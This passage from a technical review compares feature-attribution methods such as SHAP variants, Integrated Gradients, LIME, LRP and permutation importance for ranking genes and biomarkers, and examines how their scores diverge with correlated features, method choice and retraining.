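The sum runs over every set S that excludes player *i*, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. With two players A and B, the formula reduces to

φ_A = ½ × [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v(A, B) − v(B)]

where ∅ is the empty set. Take the predictor that outputs the lower of two genes' expression levels, for a patient with A = 3 and B = 1, and let a missing gene count as zero. The output is 1 with both genes and 0 in every other case. Gene A therefore gets ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5, and so does gene B.

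Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with all four of these properties: the scores add up to v(all players) − v(∅), a player who never changes the outcome gets zero, interchangeable players get equal scores, and the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the separate scores. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on a uniqueness result of this kind in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

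The uniqueness result holds only for a given function v, and a predictor does not determine v. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several ways to construct v from the same predictor and find that the resulting scores differ so much that uniqueness is no longer an argument for any one of them.

### What it means to leave a gene out

The simplest choice is to give each missing gene its value in a single baseline. Two others are more common in practice. The marginal version keeps the patient's values for the genes in S, copies the rest from a randomly drawn patient, and averages the predictions over many draws:

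v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional version draws the rest only from patients whose values for the genes in S match this patient's:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

As Sarpong and Commey point out, the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which gene expression levels are not.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the clearest possible example. The predictor is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂ completely. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. For a patient with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the calculation is as follows:

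| Quantity | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(x₁) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x₂) | 0.5 | 1 |
| v(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Score of x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

The marginal and conditional versions differ only in v(x₂). The marginal version draws x₁ from a random patient, so knowing x₂ does not help predict the output. The conditional version requires x₁ to be consistent with x₂ = 1, so x₁ must also be 1 and the output is certain. The marginal version therefore gives x₁ all the credit, while the conditional version splits it equally between x₁ and x₂.

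With ten identical copies instead of two, the conditional version would give each a tenth of the credit. A large group of correlated genes could then drop off a top-*k* list even though together they matter more than any single gene on the list.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is right in principle. They distinguish a feature in the world from the number fed into the algorithm. Changing one input leaves the others as they were, even if the features are biologically related, so the missing inputs should be drawn from their marginal distribution. They warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

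Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection to the conditional version. In their linear model of diabetes progression, 7 of the 10 features had no effect on the prediction, but it still gave those seven non-zero scores. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the model used a feature its developers had excluded.

The main objection to the marginal version is that it combines values that never occur together, so it evaluates the predictor on impossible patients.

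*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. Marginal values are true to the model and should be used to learn how a particular predictor works, while conditional values are true to the data and should be used to learn about the process behind it.

They tested each half of this argument. For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting from the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. That result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal score is βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its mean, and replacing the feature with its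 mean lowers the log odds by exactly this amount.

The other test is closer to biomarker discovery. The researchers took real expression levels of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by average absolute score under each version. At each position in the ranking, the conditional version had recovered more of the 40 true genes. When a Lasso picks a correlated gene instead of the true one, the true gene scores zero under the marginal version but still gets some credit under the conditional one.

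Replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear regression that spreads weight across correlated genes, worked about as well as computing conditional values. Marginal values recovered more true genes from the Elastic Net than from the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. Both comparisons used linear predictors and a linear simulated response, so they do not show what would happen with a neural network.

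The conditional version seems better suited to listing candidate biomarkers, because a laboratory cares more about the disease than about one trained network. But it is hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if "matching" means having exactly the same value, and every measurement is unique, then no other patient matches on even one gene and all genes get the same score.

A looser definition of matching helps only a little. Suppose a patient has average expression for every gene, and others match if they are within 0.2 standard deviations of that average. About 16% of patients match on one normally distributed gene, but only about 2 out of 500 match on three independent genes. Sundararajan and Najmi also found that the scores changed with the chosen tolerance.

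Another approach, used by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, assumes that the genes follow a joint normal distribution. For 2,000 genes, this requires estimating about two million variances and covariances from a few hundred patients.

### What each SHAP method calculates

An exact calculation needs the value of v for every set of genes. With 2,000 genes, the number of sets has 603 digits, so all SHAP methods take shortcuts.

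**KernelSHAP** works with any predictor. It draws random sets of genes, computes v for each, and fits a linear regression in which every gene has a coefficient that counts when the gene is in the set. The regression weights a set S by

(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights and all possible sets, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With a sample of sets, they are estimates that vary from run to run. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that Lundberg and Lee defined KernelSHAP with conditional expectations, but the algorithm computes marginal ones.

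**TreeSHAP** is for decision trees and tree ensembles, and has two versions. The interventional version calculates marginal Shapley values exactly for a given set of background patients, who supply the replacement values. The path-dependent version is meant to approximate conditional values. When a tree splits on a missing gene, this version follows both branches and weights them by how many training patients went each way.

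The path-dependent version can give different scores for trees that make identical predictions. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed two trees that compute the same function of two features but split on them in a different order. Their first splits fit the data almost equally well, so training could produce either tree. For 27% of cases, the features score −0.49 and −0.25 with one tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 with the other. The marginal values are the same for both trees. Users can select the path-dependent version without noticing, because the SHAP documentation lists it as the default when they supply no background data.

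**DeepSHAP** averages DeepLIFT scores over the background patients. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) describes it as fast because it needs only one backward pass per background patient. It returns the same scores on every run if the background is fixed. Chen, Covert and colleagues class it as a biased estimate of marginal Shapley values, because DeepLIFT's rules only approximate them within each layer.

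**GradientSHAP**, also called expected gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over the background patients. Integrated Gradients derives from the Aumann–Shapley value, a related rule for continuous quantities that may differ from the Shapley value.

The predictor that outputs the lower of two expression levels shows the difference. With one background patient whose expression is zero for both genes, KernelSHAP gives A and B 0.5 each if it uses all the sets. GradientSHAP gives them 0 and 1, and so does DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule. All three methods use the same predictor, patient and background, and none has any sampling noise left, so they disagree only because they divide the credit for an interaction differently.

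### Background patients and sampling noise

The background patients determine what the scores explain, just as a single baseline does. Filom and colleagues show that the expected squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of background cases. They cite the software documentation's recommendation of 100 to 1,000 cases, but some omics cohorts have only 60 patients.

How much background sampling affects a gene list depends on the predictor. In a linear model, the mean of a random background of 100 patients typically differs from a gene's true mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, which shifts that gene's score by the same amount in every patient. This can change the order of genes in a patient whose expression is near average, but for a normally distributed gene, it changes the average absolute score across the cohort by only about 0.5%. With a nonlinear predictor, the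 shift can vary between patients and the change in the average can be larger.

KernelSHAP's other source of error is the limited number of gene sets it samples. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared sampling methods on datasets with 10, 79 and 280 features. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each set with its complement had the lowest error on the two smaller datasets. On the largest, methods that spend more samples on the features with the most variable contributions did better. Adding 100 irrelevant features to the smallest dataset slowed convergence, so convergence may also be slow on omics data, where most features may be irrelevant.

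### Occlusion, ablation, LIME and permutation importance

**Feature ablation** replaces one feature, or a chosen group, with a baseline value and records how much the prediction changes. **Occlusion** does the same with a window that slides across the input. It suits images, where neighbouring pixels are related. In a table of genes, neighbouring columns are usually unrelated, so scores from a window wider than one column depend on the order of the columns.

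The Shapley value averages a gene's effect on the output over many sets of other genes, while ablating a single gene measures its effect only when all the others are present. For the predictor that outputs the lower of A and B, ablating either gene lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gene scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the prediction.

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a linear regression to the predictor's outputs on many altered copies of one patient's data. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original and uses the regression coefficients as the scores. KernelSHAP does the same with a specific set of weights. An ordinary regression on 2,000 genes needs more than 2,000 copies, unless the user adds a penalty or selects features first.

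LIME's scores depend on the size of the neighbourhood. An example is the gene whose effect rises until its expression reaches 1 and is flat afterwards, in a patient with an expression of 2. If the copies vary around the patient with a standard deviation of 1 and all have equal weight, the coefficient converges to about 0.16, which is the score SmoothGrad gives with the same noise. With a standard deviation of 2, the coefficient is about 0.31, and it approaches 0 as the neighbourhood shrinks.

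Permutation importance measures accuracy across a cohort, so a gene that changes many predictions can still score low if those changes don't make the predictions worse on average. A weak predictor also has little accuracy to lose. The survival networks of Zuo and colleagues, for example, beat guessing by only a modest margin. Shuffling one of 2,000 genes usually removes only a tiny part of that margin, and the randomness of the shuffle can easily hide that loss.

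### Correlated genes mask one another

When an attributor removes genes one at a time, correlated genes can mask one another in two ways, only one of which Shapley values prevent.

Shapley and perturbation methods can score a model differently when either of two genes is enough for its prediction. Suppose the predictor outputs the higher of A and B, and both are 1. Ablating either gene alone to zero leaves the output at 1, so both genes score 0 even though together they account for the whole prediction. The Shapley value gives each 0.5 because it also counts what a gene adds when the other is missing.

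In the second, the predictor spreads its weight across many genes. Suppose ten genes in a pathway always have the same expression, and the predictor multiplies each by 0.1 and an unrelated gene by 0.3. If all eleven genes have an expression of 1 in a patient, ablation to zero gives each pathway gene a score of 0.1 and the unrelated gene 0.3. Marginal Shapley values with a background mean of zero are the same. The unrelated gene ranks first, although the pathway as a whole contributes more than three times as much. Ablating the ten genes as a group gives the pathway a score of 1, but the user needs to know the group in advance.

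Retraining the predictor without a gene, an approach called leave-one-covariate-out, makes masking worse. It tests whether the gene adds information beyond all the others, so two genes that are exact copies both score zero, however strongly they predict the disease. MCML's *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), an article from a German machine learning centre, contrasts this approach with permutation importance. It warns that doctors could get conflicting rankings of biomarkers from the two methods because they measure different kinds of association.

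### Shuffling creates patients the predictor never saw

If two genes always rise and fall together, shuffling one of them produces artificial patients with high expression of one and low expression of the other, a combination absent from the training data. Nativel and colleagues call the inputs on which a model's predictions are satisfactory its "validity domain", and these artificial patients may be far outside it. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about removing features in general, that a predictor's output may be unreliable for combinations of values that rarely occur.

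Suppose genes A and B always have the same standardised expression, and the outcome is A plus noise. The three predictors below give every real patient the same prediction. The Shapley values are for a patient with A = B = 1, and the last column shows how much the mean squared error rises when A or B is shuffled.

| Predictor | Marginal Shapley (A, B) | Conditional Shapley (A, B) | Permutation (A, B) |
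|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 |
| 0.5A + 0.5B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 6A − 5B | 6, −5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 72, 50 |

The third predictor is deliberately extreme, and the penalties researchers often use in training would discourage its large weights. But the training data don't rule it out, because its errors appear only when A and B differ. Permutation importance gives both genes very large scores for their effect on patients who cannot exist. Marginal Shapley values and ablation to the mean, which give identical scores for these linear predictors, have the same weakness.

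The conditional values are the same for all three predictors because they use only predictions for realistic patients. In this example, they would also stay the same after retraining if they could be estimated accurately. Retraining without the gene also avoids artificial patients, but Liu and colleagues note that it can mislead when features are highly correlated. A compromise is to shuffle a gene only among patients with similar expression of the genes correlated with it. This makes the artificial patients more realistic but reintroduces the problem of defining "similar" in a small cohort.

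### Choices to fix and noise to reduce

A user can settle much of this before looking at any scores:

| Attributor | Choices to fix in advance | Variation that more sampling reduces |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | background patients | random sets of genes |
| TreeSHAP, interventional | background patients | none |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | the version itself | none |
| DeepSHAP | background patients, propagation rule | none |
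| GradientSHAP | background patients | random patients and path points |
| Occlusion and ablation | replacement value, groups or window | none |
| LIME | spread and weighting of copies, penalty | random copies |
| Permutation importance | accuracy measure, patients to shuffle | random shuffles |

Drawing the background patients at random adds variation to the results of every method that uses them, and a larger background reduces that variation.

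Fixing the random seed makes the software return the same list each time, but only more sampling makes the list more accurate. Halving the random error takes four times as many samples. If the scores near the cut-off of a top-100 list have a random error of 5% and neighbouring genes differ by 1%, reducing the error to the size of that gap would take 25 times as many samples, and separating the genes reliably would take more.

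Chen, Covert and colleagues note that existing stopping rules based on the size of the random error can end sampling while the order of the features is still changing. They suggest continuing until further samples are very unlikely to change the ranking. They also recommend that researchers using Shapley values report how they removed features, which background they used, how they estimated the values and, if they used sampling, whether the estimates had converged.

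## How far scores move between methods of one family

Researchers have found that two attributors of the same family can pick identical top features from one trained predictor, or lists that overlap no more than expected by chance. Few researchers compare gene lists directly. Most score each attributor on a test, and a large gap in scores shows that two rankings differ, but not by how many genes.

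### Six attributors on one survival network

Zuo and colleagues applied six attributors to each of their trained survival networks. By their grouping, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP are gradient methods, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and LRP are propagation methods, and permutation importance is a perturbation method. They judged the top-100 lists on three measures:

- prognostic genes, meaning genes whose own expression is associated with survival at p < 0.05
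- database hits, where a gene counts once for each of four cancer and drug databases that lists it
- stability across cross-validation folds

Zuo and colleagues rescaled each measure so that the lowest attributor got 0 and the highest got 1, then added the three. DeepSHAP came first of six with 2.571 and LRP fifth with 1.692, although both are propagation methods. Permutation importance came last with 0.261. When they scored whole families the same way, the propagation family got the maximum of 3.0. A reader who chose LRP because of that family score would have picked the second-lowest attributor.

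The median DeepSHAP list contained 37.5 prognostic genes. Zuo and colleagues report that the median was 23.7% lower for permutation importance and 31.6% lower for LRP, so DeepSHAP differed more from LRP, another propagation method, than from permutation importance, which belongs to a different family. Elsewhere they rank LRP fifth on this measure, which would put permutation importance last, but this conflicts with their overall scores. Permutation importance had the lowest median for both database hits and stability, so it scored 0 on each. Its overall score of 0.261 can therefore only come from prognostic genes, which means another attributor must have had the lowest count. Medians of 29 for permutation importance and 26 for LRP reproduce the score exactly: (29 − 26)/(37.5 − 26) = 0.261.

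The order reverses for database hits. LRP had the most, with a median of 139.5, while DeepSHAP's overall score implies a median of about 132. LRP's hits came from fewer genes with more databases per gene, which suggests that it favours well-known cancer genes. The ranking was also less consistent across cancers for database hits than for prognostic genes, with a Kendall's W of 0.34 compared with 0.66, where 1 means the attributors rank in the same order in every cancer.

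None of this shows how many genes DeepSHAP and LRP share. If one list has about 12 more prognostic genes than the other, the lists must differ in at least about 12 of their 100 genes, and possibly many more. The Kuncheva values don't measure this overlap because they compare one attributor's lists from different folds, which shows how much its list changes with retraining.

The LRP result may also depend on the implementation, which passes relevance through the activation layers unchanged. This usual practice produces the factor σ(z)/z in the path formula. The network uses SELU, which, unlike ReLU, returns negative values for negative inputs. At z = −2, SELU returns about −1.52, so LRP's factor is 0.76 while the slope is 0.24. LRP therefore gives a unit at that value about three times the weight that gradient times input would.

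The baselines differed too. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients used the mean of the training set, DeepSHAP used the whole training set, and LRP measures from zero. The methods section does not mention standardising the genes. If they were not standardised, the baseline could explain much of LRP's low count, because measuring from zero favours genes that are highly expressed in everyone.

Permutation importance was the only perturbation method in the comparison, so the results cannot show how much scores differ between methods of that family. They also give little support to the researchers' broader conclusion that perturbation methods suit omics data poorly, since KernelSHAP or LIME might have done better.

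The count of prognostic genes tests each gene alone, so a gene that matters only in combination with another counts as a miss, even if the network has learned this correctly. In a cohort that combines two types of brain tumour, the more accurate networks had fewer prognostic genes on their lists. It is also unclear how many genes would pass the test by chance. About 5 in 100 would pass at p < 0.05 even if none affected survival, and many more would pass where survival correlates with much of the genome. In lower-grade glioma, the median DeepSHAP list had 96 prognostic genes. A fair comparison would be a random list of 100 genes drawn from the same 2,000 for each cancer.

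### Four gradient methods on drug molecules

Mahindran, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured overlap directly in *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*. They trained graph neural networks, which operate on atoms and the bonds between them, to predict how strongly a drug binds a protein. One network covered kinases and another G-protein-coupled receptors, two large groups of drug targets. They scored each drug's atoms with gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU.

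Each attributor scored the atoms for each drug and protein. The top-scoring halves had an average intersection over union of 0.15 across 33,236 kinase pairs and 0.16 across 30,922 receptor pairs.

Whether those values are low depends on how many lists go into each calculation. Two random halves of a molecule have an expected intersection over union of about 1/3. For four random halves it is about 1/15, because on average 1/16 of the atoms fall in all four and 15/16 fall in at least one. Mahindran and colleagues describe the overlap as that of all four methods, and the values support this, because if they were averages over pairs of attributors, agreement would be well below chance at every threshold.

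| Atoms taken | Kinases | Receptors | Chance, four lists | Chance, two lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.0003 | 0.05 |
| Top 20% | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| Top 30% | 0.057 | 0.065 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| Top 40% | 0.097 | 0.107 | 0.029 | 0.25 |
| Top 50% | 0.153 | 0.164 | 0.067 | 0.33 |

In a molecule of 30 atoms, a value of 0.15 could mean that 4 atoms appear on all four lists and 26 on at least one. If the lists were random, about 2 would appear on all four and 28 on at least one. The attributors agree more than random lists would, but each would still give a chemist a different set of important atoms.

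One outlying method does not explain the result. If three attributors had picked the same atoms and the fourth had picked at random, the value would be about 1/3.

The comparison with 1/15 may overstate the attributors' agreement, because two of them are closely related. As Mahindran and colleagues describe it, GradientSHAP typically draws its baselines by adding a little noise to an input of zeros, so it should give nearly the same scores as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. If those two always picked the same atoms, there would be only three different lists and the chance level would rise to 1/7, or 0.14. The measured values barely exceed that. For the top 20% of atoms, the chance level for three lists is 0.016, about half the measured value, so some agreement beyond chance would remain.

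Mahindran and colleagues think agreement is low mainly because their networks predict imperfectly and so have no single settled way of reaching a prediction. That could explain why two separately trained networks differ, but it is a weaker explanation here because all four attributors were applied to the same trained network, which computes one function however accurate it is. Agreement was also slightly lower for kinases, even though predictions for them were better (a correlation with measured binding of 0.87, against 0.82 for receptors, on randomly held-out pairs).

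They also compared the atoms on all four lists with known three-dimensional structures. Of the drug atoms within 2 Å of the protein's binding pocket, 76% were on all four lists in the kinase structures and 33% in the receptor structures. Within 3 Å, the share was 15% in both. An intersection over union of 0.15 implies that roughly 10% to 15% of all a molecule's atoms are on all four lists, so only the atoms within 2 Å are clearly overrepresented.

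### Gradient methods on tissue slides and gene networks

Integrated Gradients and the simpler gradient methods can differ greatly in how well they reflect the predictor. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) tested this on 60 combinations of dataset, image encoder and network design. The networks predict a diagnosis, a molecular marker or survival from all the patches of a tissue slide together.

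Their test removes patches in steps, from the highest score to the lowest and then in reverse order, and records the prediction after each step. If the attributor is faithful, the prediction falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, so the area between the two curves is large. On each slide, the researchers ranked six methods and a random ordering by this area.

Integrated Gradients had a mean rank of 2.8. Gradient times input, squared gradients and the network's own attention weights had mean ranks between 4.4 and 5.9, where 4 is the middle of the seven ranks. In the results pooled over all settings, those three methods fell in the same group as the random ordering.

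Squared gradients were at a disadvantage in this test because they have no sign. A patch that strongly lowers the prediction gets a high score, and removing it early raises the prediction. Their low rank partly reflects that they measure sensitivity, which the test does not reward. Gradient times input has a sign, so this disadvantage doesn't explain its low rank. It still beat the random ordering on almost every slide in the two settings the researchers examined in detail. The size of the gap within the gradient family therefore depends on the task and the network.

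Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, studied a setting closer to biomarker discovery. They trained a graph network on gene expression from 1,222 breast cancer samples, linking genes by known associations between their proteins. The network reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. They then froze it and compared several attributors, including Integrated Gradients and saliency, which uses the plain gradient.

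Integrated Gradients concentrated its scores on the network neighbours of four well-known cancer genes (TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC), with enrichment of 4.4 to 11.2 times, compared with about 2 times for saliency. Across the whole ranking, however, saliency did better, with an area under the curve of about 0.6, compared with about 0.3 for Integrated Gradients and 0.5 for a random ranking. Integrated Gradients thus put a few neighbours at the very top of the list and most of them in the lower part.

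The two methods also gave quite different biological interpretations of breast cancer from the same trained network. The top 100 candidate genes from Integrated Gradients pointed mainly to protein synthesis, and those from saliency to signalling between nerve cells. The researchers chose candidates by the pattern of scores around each gene rather than the gene's own score, which may have widened the difference.

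Higgins and colleagues also built small artificial graphs in which they chose the informative nodes, because known associations are not ground truth for what a network uses. In two of the designs, 5 of the 12 nodes carried the signal, so an attributor that scored all nodes equally would put 42% of its total score on those five.

| Share of absolute score on the five true nodes | Integrated Gradients | Saliency | LRP |
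|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway (signal spread evenly) | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Cascade (signal grows along a chain) | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Saliency did little better than assigning equal scores. Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, almost exactly matched LRP, a propagation method. Saliency did best when a single node decided the outcome, ranking that node first every time, while Integrated Gradients and LRP did so 70% of the time.

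### Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP on brain recordings

Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP are much closer relatives, since one averages the other over many baselines. Ma and Wang (2026), in *EEG-Xplain*, compared them on five large pretrained networks for EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They list the five most important channels for each network and class. The numbers of channels that the two attributors share are as follows:

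| Predictor | Depression data (healthy, depressed) | Clinical recordings (normal, abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| EEGMamba | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| LaBraM | not compared | 3, 1 |
| EEGPT | not compared | 2, 5 |
| BIOT | not compared | 4, 3 |

The two attributors' five-channel lists share 3.5 channels on average. Random lists would share about 1.3 in the depression data, which has 19 channels, and between 1.1 and 1.6 in the clinical recordings, depending on how many channels the network takes. The two attributors agreed perfectly on CBraMod and no better than chance on EEGMamba's healthy class. The clinical lists come from one normal and one abnormal subject, so those ten numbers could easily change with other subjects. The depression lists average over 100 recordings per class.

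In EEGMamba's healthy class, GradientSHAP shared only one channel with Integrated Gradients, another gradient method, but four with each of the perturbation methods KernelSHAP, LIME and occlusion. Ma and Wang also masked one channel at a time and correlated the resulting loss of confidence with the attribution scores. The correlation was 0.79 for GradientSHAP and 0.53 for Integrated Gradients, so in this case GradientSHAP was probably closer to what the network used.

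### LRP rules and perturbation methods

Scores can differ even between versions of one attributor. Higgins and colleagues compared four propagation rules for LRP on their artificial graphs. When the signal was spread over several nodes, the ε-rule and the γ-rule (which favours positive contributions) always ranked one of those nodes first. The αβ-rule and the z⁺-rule (which uses only positive contributions) did so about 60% to 64% of the time. A random choice would succeed 42% of the time when 5 of 12 nodes carry the signal. The choice of rule can therefore matter as much as the choice between two named attributors, and a paper that reports only "LRP" omits it.

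The single-node task was harder in this second comparison, and the network reached only about 80% accuracy. Every LRP rule found the decisive node first in roughly 30% of cases, compared with 70% for LRP with a perfectly accurate network.

The evidence is thinner for perturbation methods. In the hospital-record comparison by Fan and colleagues, KernelSHAP was more faithful than LIME in seven of nine combinations of network and task. If each result were an independent coin toss, seven or more wins would occur about 9% of the time, but the results are not independent because they share three tasks and three networks. LIME was less faithful than random scores in three combinations, and KernelSHAP in none. LIME used only 200 altered copies per patient, so more copies might have narrowed the gap.

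The differences look larger in Ma and Wang's results on the timing of abnormal brain activity. They scored segments of each recording and compared the ranking with how much the model's confidence fell when they masked each segment. On EEGMamba the rank correlation was 1.0 for KernelSHAP, −0.3 for LIME and −0.4 for occlusion. On CBraMod it was 0.8 for both KernelSHAP and LIME but −0.7 for occlusion.

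These networks had only five segments to rank, though. Five segments have 120 possible orders, and a correlation of 0.8 or more arises by chance about once in 15 attempts. The negative values for occlusion are also odd, because occlusion works by masking segments. They may have arisen because the attributor replaced masked segments with something other than the random noise used in the test, or they may be due to chance.

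### Cases of close agreement

Methods of one family can also agree closely. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a user study on a model that detects brief arousals in sleep recordings, includes an exploratory comparison of DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP. The rank correlation between their overall channel scores was 0.93. The two attributors agreed on the leading channels but ranked a few others quite differently.

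Zuo and colleagues would count that as agreement between families, and so would Koenen and Wright, although they divide the methods into families differently. Agreement over time was weaker for some channels, including a few with high overall scores, so averaging probably hid part of the disagreement. The averaged scores are what matter for ranking genes across a cohort, but a correlation over all channels does not show how many genes on a list of 100, drawn from 2,000, would stay on it.

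There is a theoretical reason to expect some of this agreement. According to Sarpong and Commey, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients give almost the same scores when the network has only linear layers and simple monotone activations, both methods use the same single baseline, and the input is close to that baseline. Skip connections, attention and concatenation break the equivalence. This is consistent with the results on hospital records, where DeepLIFT did worse than random scores only on networks with attention. A plain feed-forward network on gene expression meets the architectural conditions, so the two methods may agree better there, although a tumour's expression profile can be far from the average patient's.

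Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, LRP and a perturbation method that feeds the network one patch at a time were often about equally faithful. On CBraMod's abnormal recording, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, LIME and occlusion all picked the same five channels, and KernelSHAP picked four of them. A network that is nearly linear over the relevant range would produce this result, because attributors with the same baseline would then give nearly the same scores. Ma and Wang did not test whether CBraMod is nearly linear in this range.

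*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train predictors so that attributors agree more. Because developers can control the amount of disagreement this way, high agreement does not prove that the scores are right.

Early work emphasised disagreement. Krishna and colleagues cite a comparison by Neely and colleagues in which LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP disagreed, as measured by Kendall's tau. From their own 2022 experiments on six attributors, four datasets and eight predictors, Krishna and colleagues concluded that attributors often disagree. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

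### The measurements side by side

The comparisons use different measures, so their values are not directly comparable. Each value is meaningful only relative to its own chance level. In each of the last two rows, both methods measure from a baseline, but Zuo and colleagues place them in different families.

| Family and attributors | Data | Measure | Value | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation: DeepSHAP, LRP | gene expression, 15 cancers | prognostic genes in the top 100 | 37.5 and 26 | at least 5, varies by cancer |
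| Propagation: LRP with ε or γ, LRP with αβ or z⁺ | artificial graphs, spread signals | true node ranked first | 1.0 and 0.60–0.64 | 0.42 with 5 true nodes of 12 |
| Gradient: four attributors | drug atoms | four-way intersection over union, top half | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Gradient: Integrated Gradients, two simpler methods | tissue slides, 60 settings | mean faithfulness rank out of 7 | 2.8 and 4.4–5.9 | 4 if all were equal |
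| Gradient: Integrated Gradients, saliency | breast cancer gene network | area under the curve for neighbours of cancer genes | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gradient: Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP | EEG, 14 comparisons | shared channels in the top 5 | 1 to 5, mean 3.5 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Perturbation: KernelSHAP, LIME | hospital records | combinations where KernelSHAP was more faithful | 7 of 9 | 4.5 of 9 |
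| Baseline methods: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | hospital records | combinations where Integrated Gradients was more faithful | 8 of 9 | 4.5 of 9 |
| Baseline methods: DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP | sleep recordings | rank correlation over all channels | 0.93 | 0 |

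## How far scores move when the predictor is retrained or redesigned

Retraining the same network on the same data can move a molecule from the top of the ranking to below the median, and training on a different sample of patients can replace most of a top-50 list. These comparisons keep the attributor fixed, so the changes come mainly from the predictor.

### Equal accuracy from different genes

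In this example, two genes, A and B, again always have the same standardised expression, and the outcome equals that expression. A linear predictor w₁ × A + w₂ × B is perfect whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps that reduce the error. Because A and B are identical, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

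| Starting weights (A, B) | Final weights (A, B) | Top gene |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | A |
| −0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | B |

Both predictors are perfect, and the random start alone decides which gene ranks first.

Real genes are rarely exact copies, but strong correlation has nearly the same effect. If A and B have a correlation of 0.99, their sum has a variance of 3.98 and their difference a variance of 0.02. Gradient descent then corrects errors in the difference between the weights about 200 times more slowly than errors in their sum. Training may well stop before it removes the effect of the starting weights.

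A penalty on the squared weights breaks the tie between identical genes by favouring equal weights. Logistic regression with this penalty has a single best solution for a given dataset and penalty strength, but neural networks generally have many good solutions even with a penalty.

Many different predictors can have about the same accuracy. This is called the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, credits the idea to Leo Breiman's 2001 work. The Rashomon set contains every predictor whose error is within a chosen ε of the lowest achievable error. Small cohorts make it hard to rule any of these predictors out. With 15 test samples, one mistake changes the accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, so smaller differences between two networks are undetectable.

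Bensmail measured how much a gene list can change among predictors of similar accuracy by fitting 10,000 penalised logistic regressions, with 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 train-test splits. The models used 1,000 genes to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. The top-50 lists from the two ends of the penalty range had a Jaccard index of 0.505, so they shared about 34 genes.

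Whether some genes ranked in the top 50 depended almost entirely on how strongly the model was penalised. With LIME as the attributor, *HMGCS2* was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly penalised models and in none for weakly penalised models. *CCK* showed the opposite pattern, appearing in 2 splits for strongly penalised models and 87 for weakly penalised ones. Every model within a split used the same patients, so differences between patients cannot explain this.

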